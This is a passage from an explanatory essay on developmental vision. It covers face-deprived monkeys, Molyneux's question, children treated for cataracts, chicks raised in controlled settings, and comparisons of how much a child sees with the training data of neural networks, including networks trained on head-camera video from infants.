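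Age may explain part of the disagreement. Arcaro and colleagues didn't show their deprived monkeys any faces until the animals were more than 90 days old. Human newborns' tendency to follow face-like patterns fades after a month or two, and a similar tendency in monkeys could have appeared and faded before the first test. The monkeys could also look at hands in the photographs instead of faces. An animal that has learned to associate hands with food and play might prefer hands to faces and still prefer faces to an object such as a clothes peg.

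Telling faces apart may not require anything specific to faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a network trained on images of objects, with no faces in them. The network could still sort faces from other things and tell one face from another, although the part that responded to faces was less specialised than usual. Sugita's monkeys also had months of practice with objects, so even a solid finding that they could tell faces apart would be weak evidence of an innate ability for faces.

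After the masked-rearing experiment, the monkeys lived with others and saw faces every day. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three such monkeys after two, three and five years of this experience. Only the one with five years' experience had lost its bias toward hands. In all three, cells in the region responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers also showed them the faces of 18 monkeys with threatening and neutral expressions. They could tell from the cells' activity which face or expression an ordinary monkey was seeing, but could not do so reliably for the deprived monkeys. A later summary by Sharma and colleagues is more positive about late learning. It reports that the deprived monkeys came to look at faces and developed cells selective for them, although the confusion with hands and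 the poor tuning to identity remained. Seeing faces late therefore seems to produce an interest in them, but not the normal fine tuning.

### Molyneux's question

Experiments like these would be unethical with people, but some children are born with cataracts that go untreated for years. Philosophers argued about such cases long before anyone could study them properly. In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a globe by touch, would know which was which just by looking if he gained his sight.

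Molyneux and Locke thought that a man born blind who gained his sight could not tell a cube from a sphere by looking, even if he knew them by touch, because he would not yet have learned how a corner that presses into his hand looks to his eye. Berkeley agreed, and thought that the ideas of sight and touch had nothing in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* lists Leibniz among those who thought the man could. Leibniz objected to Locke's condition that the man must answer "at first sight", since newly opened eyes might need time to recover. In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy whose cataracts he had treated. The boy thought everything he saw touched his eyes. Berkeley took this as confirmation of his view, while Voltaire, Diderot and others thought it proved little.

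Nearly three centuries later, Richard Held and his colleagues investigated the question by testing five children in India, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark, and two could also tell where a bright light was, but none could make out shapes. The researchers tested them within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, using 20 pairs of large toy blocks. A child saw or felt one block, then had to pick it out from two.

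When both steps used touch, the children were right 98% of the time. When both used sight, they were right 92% of the time, so they could see the differences between the blocks. But when they felt a block and then had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Three of the children took the test again later, with new blocks and no training in between. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* puts their score at about 80%. Two of them returned after five days and a week, and the third after nearly five months, so the common description of this as learning within days fits only the first two. Even so, a few days of ordinary life seem to be enough for a large improvement. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told a reporter that this was too fast for much rewiring, and that the children were "not starting from zero".

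Critics have focused on what the children could see at first. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* sets out the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the children might have passed the sight-only test by matching simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing the blocks as solid shapes. They would then have had nothing to compare with the shapes they had felt, so their failure would be weak evidence about whether sight and touch are linked from the start. Held and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that the children improved because they quickly learned to see in three dimensions, but thought it unlikely because newly sighted people usually take months to learn to separate objects from their surroundings. They suggested instead that the children learned to match corners, edges and curves.

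Tests on newborns avoid one problem with these studies, because newborns' visual systems have not spent years without input. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton reported that babies about a month old looked longer at a dummy with the shape they had just sucked, but Daphne Maurer and colleagues could not repeat the result twenty years later. The evidence from newly hatched chicks is clearer. In 2024 Elisabetta Versace and colleagues kept chicks in the dark with either smooth or bumpy objects, then turned on the light. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth*, the chicks recognised by sight what they had only touched. This suggests that brains can link touch and sight without any experience of using them together, at least in a bird that has to find its way around within hours of hatching. People may not have the same link, and bumpiness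 is simpler to recognise than a cube.

The children in Held's study came from Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reports that even people who were blind for many years learned an impressive amount, though they had lasting problems. The newly sighted seem to learn much of this from motion. At first they rely on it to work out which parts of a scene belong together, and later they can do this with still pictures. Four-month-olds, who see a partly hidden rod as whole only if it moves, may be at a similar stage. But some abilities don't have to be learned this way, since newly sighted children see the Müller-Lyer illusion almost at once.

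### What remains wrong after early cataracts

Babies born with cataracts in richer countries usually have surgery within months, so they miss only a short part of their visual development. In 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues tested 14 people who had missed their first two to six months of pattern vision and had been able to see for at least nine years since. The participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face. They performed normally when the faces had different eyes and mouths, but poorly when only the distances between the features differed.

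Children normally don't become fully sensitive to these distances until their teens, and babies of two months can hardly see them. Yet missing input at that age harmed an ability that developed years later, which Maurer and her colleagues call a sleeper effect. This is a good reason to be careful about concluding that an ability can't depend on early experience just because it appears late. The early months may provide a foundation for later learning about faces.

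Other face skills survive early visual deprivation. *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation on the development* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people treated for cataracts could detect faces, read emotional expressions, and tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes or mouth, but had more trouble remembering faces and automatically following another person's gaze.

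Mattioni and colleagues also scanned 15 adults treated for early cataracts and 16 people with normal sight as they looked at 30 pictures of faces, bodies, houses, tools and words. One person in the cataract group was left out of the analysis. In the primary visual cortex, the cataract group's activity carried less information about which of the six faces or six houses was on the screen. In the higher areas that deal with categories, the two groups were alike. Many researchers expected the reverse, because higher areas get much of their input from lower ones, so damage should accumulate along the way.

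Poor eyesight on the day of the scan did not explain this. When people with normal vision looked at pictures blurred to match the cataract group's eyesight, both their lower and higher visual areas did worse. The cataract group's higher areas had apparently adapted to imperfect input over the years. Mattioni and colleagues found a similar result in a network. When they trained it on degraded pictures, its early layers did badly, but its later layers separated the categories as well as those of a network trained only on clear pictures. When they trained it on clear pictures and degraded only the test pictures, the later layers did not reach that level. However, the network was trained on degraded pictures throughout and had no period without patterns, so it is a better model of living with blurred sight than of early blindness.

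The study provides less evidence about long deprivation. Mattioni and colleagues report that participants were blind for roughly 100 days on average, but the figures they list for the 15 participants average about 72, and three people lacked pattern vision for ten days or less. All 15 had since spent many years looking at faces and houses. The monkeys raised by masked staff missed far more experience with faces and were much younger when researchers scanned them. Mattioni and colleagues also mention a preliminary report on monkeys kept in darkness for a year. The monkeys' primary visual cortex seemed unimpaired, but their higher visual areas responded to pictures without distinguishing between categories. A short period without vision at the beginning of life may cause a different kind of damage than a very long one.

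Starting with sharp vision may even be a disadvantage. A child who gains sight at age ten begins with much sharper vision than a newborn has. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces and found that networks trained on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later performed best across a range of blur. They suggested that a newborn's poor eyesight pushes the brain to combine information over large parts of a face, and that children treated late miss this stage. So far the evidence for this explanation is stronger in networks than in children.

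### The visual cortex of people born blind

Several experiments have found something like the visual cortex's divisions between categories in people blind from birth or early life, which would not be expected if sight created those divisions. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, people blind from early life listened to simple drawings of faces and houses through a device that turns pictures into sound. In every participant, the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces in sighted people, was more active for faces. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found responses selective for faces in much the same part of the brain when people born blind explored 3D-printed models with their fingers.

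Other studies have found that blind people's brains have areas for bodies and for written words in the usual places. The word area is especially informative because nobody could have inherited a region for reading. If it is in the same place in people who read braille, something besides vision must determine its location. The best candidate is probably its connections to the rest of the brain, including language areas. A face area could likewise form where the visual cortex is well connected to areas that deal with other people.

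This also suggests how blind people could have a face area when the monkeys raised by masked staff did not. Blind people have touched faces, heard voices and learned that faces matter, while the monkeys had almost none of this experience. The research on blind people shows that the experience need not be visual, but neither result shows that a face area can form without any experience of faces. Held's results with blocks suggest that blind people would still be unable to recognise a face by sight if their eyes suddenly worked. Their visual cortex also processes things it normally doesn't, such as speech, so activity there can be hard to interpret.

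### Chicks that see one object

Monkeys and children always see many things that researchers can't record. Justin Wood's laboratory has more control over what its animals see because it uses chicks, which need no parental care and can walk soon after hatching. The laboratory uses controlled rearing, in which the experimenter decides everything an animal sees from birth or hatching. The chicks hatch in darkness and then live alone in a chamber where two walls are screens and the only objects are those shown on the screens.

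*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) describes the main experiment, which Wood first reported in 2013. For a week, each chick saw one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous thing they see, so this object took the place of a mother. In the second week, the object appeared on one wall from an unfamiliar angle, and a different object appeared on the other wall. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. The task was hard because turning one of these objects could change the image more than swapping it for the other. The chicks still did well with all 11 new views.

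In *Newly Hatched Chicks Solve the Visual Binding Problem*, chicks grew up with only one object, which had a different coloured shape on each of its two faces. Chicks whose object had a purple circle and a yellow triangle could tell it from one with a purple triangle and a yellow circle, so they had remembered which colour went with which shape.

In 2018 Samantha Wood and Justin Wood reported that chicks did much worse at recognising an object from new views if the object they grew up with had not changed smoothly over time. Those chicks had plenty of light and saw an object all day, but they did not see one view change gradually into the next. This is strong evidence that chicks learn to recognise objects across views, rather than being born able to, and that they learn by linking images that come close together in time.

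Pandey and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn the same thing from the same input. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around it, recording 80,000 small pictures for each of the four versions of the rearing experiment. They used these for self-supervised training of transformers, with a rule that makes a frame's description similar to those of the next two frames and different from the rest. If s₁ and s₂ are its similarities to the next two frames, the quantity to make small is

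−log [ (e^(s₁/0.5) + e^(s₂/0.5)) / (the same kind of term added up over all the other frames) ]

Suppose there are only four other frames. If all four are equally similar to the current one, the fraction is a half and the result is 0.69. If the next two have a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.83 and the result falls to 0.18. The network can lower the result by giving similar descriptions to views of one object as it turns, which is necessary for recognising the object later.

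The trained transformers matched or outperformed the chicks, while untrained ones did worst. Performance improved as Pandey and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 1,250 to 80,000. Convolutional networks, which have a stronger inductive bias for images, scored 7.3% higher than the main type of transformer and 19.6% higher than another. Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need more data than newborn animals do.

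Whether the chick or the network learns from less data depends on how one counts. At ten pictures a second, the network's 80,000 pictures would take about two and a quarter hours to view, far less than a chick's visual experience in a week. But the network went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn's brain takes in about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in a week. The chick therefore sees more distinct images than the network but fewer in total, so neither clearly learns from less. The comparison does undermine the common argument that animals learn from almost nothing, since a week with a single object can supply millions of different images.

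A more serious weakness is the readout, the procedure that turns a network's internal descriptions into an answer. Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each network, using 11,000 labelled pictures of the two objects. A chick gets no labels, and it first sees the second object during the test. In the strictest version, the classifier saw each object from only one range of angles, and the transformers still did as well as the chicks. With no labels at any stage, the transformers scored above chance, which is a weaker result than matching a chick. The networks also learned from pictures in a fixed order, while a chick decides where to go and what to look at.

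A later experiment limits how much of a chick's vision such a network could explain. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Elizabeth Spelke and others raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever went behind another. These chicks still passed tests of whether they expected a hidden object to stay where it was. Other chicks grew up with an object that jumped to a different place whenever it was out of sight. They saw this thousands of times but behaved like chicks raised in a normal world.

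This resembles the chickens raised with light from below, which still treated it as coming from above. A learner that relied only on what it saw should have come to expect the jump. The result is some of the best evidence for Spelke's principle of continuity, though in a bird. A sceptic could say that the chicks inherited a simpler rule, to go where they last saw their mother, and have no expectation about objects in general. Even so, they would not have learned that rule from what they had seen.

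### What needs experience, and for what

The table sorts the main findings by the role that visual experience seems to play. Some entries rest on a single species or laboratory.

| Capacity | Evidence | Role of visual experience |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a hidden object to stay put | Chicks do so even after seeing the opposite | Not needed |
| Map of the visual field in higher visual areas | Present in newborn monkeys | Not needed |
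| Recognising by sight a texture or shape known by touch | Immediate in chicks, but takes days in newly sighted children | Not needed in chicks, unclear in people |
| Broad categories in the higher visual cortex | Normal after short early blindness, and partly present in people born blind | Other senses can partly replace it |
| Cortical cells that respond to both eyes | Present in very young kittens, then lost if one eye is closed | Keeps the capacity |
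| Sharp eyesight | Stays at the newborn level behind dense cataracts | Creates the capacity |
| Recognising an object from new angles | Poor in chicks that never saw smooth motion | Creates or greatly improves the capacity |
| Face patches | Absent or abnormal in monkeys raised without faces | Probably creates them, though loss is possible |
| Judging the distances between facial features | Poor for years after early cataracts | Early sight prepares for later learning |

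Whether a visual ability needs experience doesn't depend simply on how complex it is. Sharp eyesight is among the most basic visual abilities, yet it needs light to develop. Chicks expect a hidden object to persist without being taught, though this seems much more like knowledge. Experience may matter most where the right answer depends on details that genes can't easily specify in advance, such as the exact optics of a growing eye or the faces an animal will have to recognise. Hidden objects have persisted throughout the history of life, so an animal loses nothing by inheriting the expectation that they will.

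## How much a child sees, and what machines learn from the same footage

Justin Wood's laboratory can record everything a chick sees in its first week. Nobody can do this for a child, but people debating what machines need to learn from often use a rough estimate of how much children see. Researchers have also more directly tested what a child's experience could teach by training networks on video from cameras worn on toddlers' heads.

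### LeCun's estimate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, compared a four-year-old with a large language model. He assumed that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day, that the two optic nerves contain 2 million fibres, and that each fibre carries 1 byte (8 bits) per second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the child has received

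16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about 115 trillion. For the language model, he assumed 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at 3 bytes each:

3 × 10¹³ × 3 = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or 90 trillion. Someone reading for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through that much text, but the child is still ahead by 28%.

An earlier estimate gave the child a much larger lead. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 bytes per second for each fibre and a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. This gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model, with the child overtaking it after about 300 waking hours. The ratio has since fallen by a factor of 45, of which a factor of 10 comes from a lower estimate of the rate per fibre and 4.5 from the larger amount of text.

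LeCun uses the estimate to argue that text alone can't produce human-level AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he concludes that most of what people know comes from "observation and interaction with the real world, not through language". He also has a commercial interest in the question. Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which plans to build systems that learn from video and other sensor data.

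The rate per fibre is the least certain number in the calculation. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) scaled up measurements of single cells to the roughly one million output cells of a human retina, and estimated that the retina sends data at about the speed of an Ethernet connection. Xie and Alanwar give this as 10 million bits per second, which is 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, per second for each fibre. That supports LeCun's newer figure, but measurements in animals vary widely. According to *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, two groups of cells in guinea pig retinas carried averages of 13 and 21 bits per second, while cells in rabbit retinas carried only 2 or 3 in response to flashing spots.

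LeCun's older figure of 80 bits per second is probably closer to a maximum. Discover Magazine's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out* attributes a similar figure, 100 bits per second, to a neuron firing 50 times a second and conveying 2 bits each time.

A bigger problem is that the total doesn't depend on what the child sees. The calculation only multiplies waking hours by the number of optic nerve fibres and an assumed data rate per fibre, so a child who spent four years facing a blank wall would get the same 115 trillion bytes. It estimates how much data the optic nerves could have carried, which is only loosely related to how much there was to learn.

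### Other ways of counting

Much of the signal in the optic nerves is repetitive, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene and most moments look like the one before. Video compression removes much of this kind of repetition. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives the rate of a high-quality YouTube stream as about 8 million bits, or 1 million bytes, per second. At that rate, a child's 16,000 hours come to about 58 trillion bytes, which is less than the language model's text.

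The brain seems to compress its input much further. *The restless brain* estimates that only 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the primary visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. That adds up to 72 billion bytes over four years, less than a thousandth of the text.

Some estimates are lower still. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put a person's overall throughput at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. Four years at 10 bits per second would be only 72 million bytes. But this figure, which Xie and Alanwar describe as contested, measures how fast people act on information, and a child could learn a lot from a scene without acting on it at the time.

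Another option is to count fixations, the short pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. If a child makes three a second, a typical rate for adults, the total is about 170 million. Huber and colleagues made a similar image count to compare children with networks. This kind of count puts a four-year-old close to the 200 million photographs used to train FaceNet, a face-recognition network.

A child sees far fewer distinct scenes than there are in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled internet photographs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, most of different scenes, so a child would have to see nearly 900 new scenes every day to match it by the age of four.

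The table compares several of these counts. Text is uncompressed in every row, which inflates the machine's total relative to the child's in the rows where the child's data are compressed.

| What is counted | Child's first four years | Machine's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes leaving the eyes, at 1 per fibre per second | 115 trillion | 90 trillion (text) |
| Bytes of compressed video | 58 trillion | 90 trillion (text) |
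| Bytes reaching the primary visual cortex | 72 billion | 90 trillion (text) |
| Fixations, or photographs | 170 million | 200 million (FaceNet) |
| Hours of video | 16,000 | 1 million (V-JEPA 2) |
| Words | As few as 6 million by age five | 20 trillion |

V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video network that LeCun praises in the same lecture, was trained on about 60 times as much visual footage as a four-year-old has seen in their life. The figure for words comes from Frank (2023), who estimated how much language a child hears in an environment with little speech. Even his upper estimate for a 20-year-old who reads a lot, 400 million words, is 1/50,000 of what the language model is trained on.

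Children blind from birth also pose a problem for any argument based on visual data, because they learn to talk and reason with almost none of LeCun's 115 trillion bytes. A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that leading AI models train on.

None of these units is the correct one. LeCun's estimate is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks children learn from very little input. It doesn't show that children have a data advantage over machines that also learn from video, and it can't show how much of a child's input is useful for learning.

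### The same few objects

Repetition might be useful in itself. In a diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis recorded everything her one-year-old son saw that the family called a "duck". Three objects dominated: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that her son would be unable to generalise from so few examples.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found the same pattern in video from head cameras worn by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They took 11,549 images, one every five seconds, from 87 mealtimes and noted each bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. On average, 48% of an infant's views of a category were of a single object, such as one particular cup, and 78% were of the three most common objects.

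These repeated views varied. A cup looks different when it is upside down, on the floor or half hidden behind a bowl. Ramirez and colleagues compared the colours in every pair of images from the same infant and category, and found clusters of very similar images with some links between the clusters, a pattern they call "lumpy". They then built small artificial training sets with a similar pattern. After little training on these sets, networks could recognise new members of a category.

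This could help explain how infants learn categories from so few objects. A child might learn from a cluster of similar views which changes in an image don't matter, while the links connect that cluster to less familiar examples. But infants probably see the same cup and table more often at mealtimes. Comparing the colours of whole images also makes two pictures of the same kitchen count as similar, even if the cup looks different.

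### Training networks on a child's view

SAYCam, one of the best-known collections of head-camera video, follows three children, S, A and Y, between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Their families usually recorded an hour or two a week. The collection has 194 hours from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. The 194 hours are about 2% of the time S was awake over those two years.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained a separate set of networks on each child's video. Most were transformers, chosen for their weak inductive bias. In the most successful method, two copies of a network receive differently altered versions of the same frame, perhaps cropped in different places or with the colours changed, and training makes their outputs more similar. This stage uses no labels.

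Orhan and Lake then tested the networks on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places and outlining objects in photographs. On average, the networks trained on one child's footage reached 65% to 70% of the score of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. The results were similar for all three children.

A child's point of view gave no clear advantage. A network trained on 200 hours of head-camera video from adults scored 66%, and one trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips scored 75%. The child-trained networks also gave more weight to backgrounds. When a related network filled in the bottom half of a picture, it got the colours and rough outline right but had trouble with details such as a dog's legs.

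In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used video from S to study word learning. Scientific American reports that they trained a network on 61 hours of footage and sound. The network received video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training made its representations of a frame and an utterance more alike if the two occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. Given a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

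This was good evidence that a child can learn the names of some objects just because words and objects tend to occur together. However, the network received transcripts already divided into words, while a baby has to work out where each word begins and ends in a stream of sound.

Orhan and Lake also gave their networks help that infants don't get. On nearly all of the tasks, they used labelled examples to train a simple readout on top of the finished network, including more than a million photographs for ImageNet. Their results show that a child's video contains enough information to produce useful descriptions of images, but not how an infant could use those descriptions without labels.

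### Predicting the next moment

The Zero-shot World Model is an attempt to solve this problem. "Zero-shot" means it performs a task without training examples of that task. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues trained it on BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years.

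During training, the network sees pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is a square of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into 1,024 small patches. The network receives the whole of the first frame but only a random 10% of the patches from the second, about 102 of them. It has to predict the rest of the second frame, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

the average of (actual pixel value − predicted pixel value)²

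over the missing patches.

Suppose a child pushes a cup across a table. The first frame shows what the cup looks like, but not where it will go. A few patches from the second frame might show part of the handle in a new place. To predict the remaining patches, the network has to infer that the rest of the cup has moved with the handle and that the table hasn't. The easiest way to do well on many such pairs is to get appearance from the first frame and movement from the few patches of the second.

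Aw and colleagues hid a fifth of the second frame from the network and measured its errors only there. Showing the network patches covering 1% of the second frame cut the error by 65% compared with showing it none of that frame, and showing it 10% cut the error by 90%. This is another sign of how repetitive video is, which makes counting bytes misleading. The repetition also makes prediction possible, since nobody could predict the next frame of random noise.

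### Reading off motion, depth and objects

After training, Aw and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed. To get answers from it, they make a small change to its input and compare its predictions with and without the change.

To find out where a point has moved, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. The network has learned to carry the appearance of things from the first frame to the second, so it carries the dot as well. If x is the point's position, then

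movement = (place where the two predictions differ most) − x

For example, if the dot was 100 pixels from the left edge and the predictions differ most at 112 pixels, the point has moved 12 pixels to the right.

The same method can estimate depth from a pair of images taken by two cameras side by side, like a pair of eyes. A nearby point shifts more between the two views than a distant one, so if one point shifts by 20 pixels and another by 5, the second is farther away. The network was trained on video from single cameras, but it presumably learned something similar from frames in which the child's head moved sideways.

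To find an object in a single picture, such as a mug on a desk, Aw and colleagues give a network the picture and a second frame that is mostly hidden. The second frame shows only one patch of the mug, moved about 30 pixels, and the corners of the picture. The corners stay in place so that the network doesn't mistake the change for camera movement. The network predicts the rest of the frame, and whatever it moves along with the patch counts as part of the object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

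This resembles Kellman and Spelke's rod-and-block experiment, in which four-month-olds seemed to treat things that moved together as one object. But the infants saw real movement, whereas the network predicts what would happen if part of a still object moved.

A similar method tests simple physics. The network sees a hand beside one or two objects and then a patch showing where the hand went. It has to predict what happened to the objects, for example whether pushing one cup into another makes the second cup move.

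### What it learned from 868 hours and from one child

The network trained on BabyView did about as well as several systems trained on labelled examples of the task. Aw and colleagues built it in two sizes, with 170 million and 1 billion weights, which scored 61.6% and 65.0% on a test of tracking points in real videos. DPFlow, a specialised system trained on labelled motion, scored 62.5% when it was also limited to two frames.

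The networks correctly judged which of two points was further away 94% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The main set for this test had only 103 examples, so the difference between the two sizes may be due to chance. People looking at a single image scored 84.5% on the same kind of task, but the networks had the advantage of two views.

To score how well each model found objects, Aw and colleagues divided the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines by the total area the two covered. Both versions of the Zero-shot World Model scored about 50%, against 62% for SAM 2, a leading system trained on a huge number of outlines drawn by people. DINOv3, a self-supervised network trained on the same baby video, scored 48% on images of the same size and 52% on sharper ones. The Zero-shot World Model's advantage over other self-supervised methods is therefore least clear on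 this test.

The model got about 95% of the physics tests right, but the standard was fairly low, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to what happened than to the starting picture. On a finer scale, where 1 means a perfect match, the larger network scored 0.93 for the movement of a single object and between 0.74 and 0.79 when one object was supporting another.

Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This is less than 1% of LeCun's 16,000 hours, but the network did about as well as before on most tasks. This held even when it saw the clips only once and in order of the child's age, with each day's clips shuffled. Many networks forget what they learned earlier when their training data change over time, so this makes the result more relevant to children, who can't go back over what they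 saw when they were younger.

Training the larger version on more varied data, about 7,000 hours of video from the internet and research collections, still raised its tracking score from 65% to 74% and its score for outlining objects from 50% to 61%.

### Was it the training or the readout?

A sophisticated readout could make an ordinary network score well, so Aw and colleagues tested the training method and the readout separately. They kept the network's design and the video the same but varied how much of each frame the network received during training. They also tried a simpler readout, which tracks a point by finding the patch in the other frame whose internal description is most similar. It outlines objects by grouping patches with similar descriptions within one picture. The table gives the scores as percentages.

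| Shown in training | Motion, matching | Motion, small changes | Depth, matching | Depth, small changes | Objects, matching | Objects, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | 52.6 | 61.6 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 41.7 | 49.6 |
| 10% of each frame | 34.4 | 54.2 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 55% of each frame | 12.7 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 73.8 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

Making small changes worked better than matching in every case, and the original training method worked best with either readout. The networks in the top and bottom rows saw the same total amount, equal to 110% of one frame, but the one in the bottom row did far worse because its training divided that amount differently between the frames. When most of the second frame is hidden, the network has to work out how things moved from the few visible patches, so changing one of them later has a clear effect.

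The better readout made more difference to some results than others. For the network with 10% of each frame visible, it raised the depth score by only about two points, but it brought the score for outlining objects to within two points of the best.

### Learned content, built-in machinery

The Zero-shot World Model learned from video that a cup moves as a whole and that a distant point shifts less than a near one. People supplied its transformer design, training rule and readouts. Aw and colleagues call this combination of learned content and built-in machinery "architectural nativism", a term from an older book on child development.

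The results weaken the argument that an infant's visual input is too sparse and noisy to teach it about objects. The network learned something like two of the three principles that Spelke thinks are built in, cohesion and contact. It predicts that parts of an object move together, and that a push moves the object the hand touches but not a separate one.

The experiments don't address continuity, because the network processes only two frames at a time and can't track an object that went behind a screen a few seconds earlier. Some of the best evidence for nativism is also about continuity. Wood and Spelke's chicks kept expecting objects to stay where they were hidden, even after seeing thousands of examples of objects that didn't.

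A nativist could also object that Aw and colleagues built part of the answer into the readout. To find objects, the readout moves one patch and counts everything that moves with it as the same object, which is very like assuming cohesion. But the readout doesn't specify which parts of a picture move together, so the network had to learn that. It seems that the network learned about particular scenes, while Aw and colleagues supplied the idea that parts that move together form an object.

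Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built similar readouts into infants' brains as fixed circuits. Instructions like "change this, compare, and see what moved" are short, so they would fit easily in a genome that has no room for a list of connections. Infants might also learn such procedures. This part of the proposal is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by how well the procedures work in an artificial network.

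The model also has no names for things and no categories such as "cup" or "dog", so it doesn't explain how children acquire them. It makes only one prediction for each pair of frames, so when several outcomes are possible, it tends to produce a blurred average of them.

### Why "learnable" doesn't mean "learned"

Even if a network can learn an ability from a child's video, infants could have inherited it. A network could probably learn from ordinary video that hidden objects usually reappear, but that wouldn't weaken the evidence that chicks expect this without having learned it. Evolution may favor inheriting an ability that an animal could have learned, if having it from the start is safer or faster.

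The footage also comes from children older than the infants in the comparison. The children in BabyView were at least about five months old, and the child in the 132-hour test was nine months old at the start, but in some experiments infants can already see the moving rod as whole at two months. The network therefore learned about objects from scenes that those infants hadn't yet seen, and its video was much sharper than their sight. A better test would be to train a network only on what babies see in their first eight weeks, blurred to match their vision.

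The order in which the network acquires its abilities could also be compared with that of infants. Aw and colleagues measured how much training the network needed to make 80% of its eventual improvement on each task. Depth took 5% of the training, physics 9%, motion 17% and outlining objects about 70%. Infants seem to follow a different order, since some can see the rod as whole at two months but stereo vision begins at about three. Aw and colleagues warn against reading much into the network's order because some of their tests are harder than others, and the same warning applies to the comparison with infants.

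They also found that the network's internal activity can predict activity in the visual cortex of adult humans and monkeys, with its early layers matching early visual areas. But all the networks they compared showed this pattern, including ones trained on ordinary internet images, so the match is weak evidence that infants learn the way this network does.

Orhan and Lake point out that the standard way of training networks is biologically implausible. If brains can't do anything equivalent, they may learn less than networks do from the same video and need more built-in help. The experiments would then overestimate what infants can learn.

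### What the camera leaves out

Other differences could make the experiments underestimate infants, because a head camera records only part of what a child experiences. When a toddler picks up a cup, the video shows the hand and the cup but not the cup's weight or how it feels as it lifts off the table. Touch can show directly where one object ends and another begins, which the network has to work out from the image. Touch can also correct visual mistakes, as it did when Adams and her colleagues retrained people's assumption about light.

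Children also choose what to do next. A child who wonders what is behind a box can crawl around it, but a network trained on video gets a view of the other side only if the video shows it. The network is in much the same position as the carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment. Orhan and Lake note that the child has already structured this video to some extent, by turning toward interesting things and bringing them close. The network benefits from those choices but can't make its own, and one that could might learn more from the same number of hours.

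The camera shows where a child's head is pointing, but the eyes can move without the head. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so a child looking at a spoon sees the spoon sharply and the rest of the kitchen blurred. SAYCam's frames, at 640 by 480 pixels, have the same resolution everywhere and much less detail than a person sees at the centre of their gaze. Orhan and Lake compare eye movements with the random cropping they used in training, which also presents different parts of a scene at different scales. But a random crop is as likely to show a patch of wall as a face, while a child tends to look at things that matter.

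The footage also lacks information about the child's own movements. When everything in a video shifts left, the network has to infer from the image that the camera turned right. This is why Aw and colleagues had to hold the corners of their test pictures still. A child can use the balance organs in the inner ear, and the commands the brain sends to the muscles, to tell whether the head or the cup moved.

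## Whether trained networks recognise objects as people do

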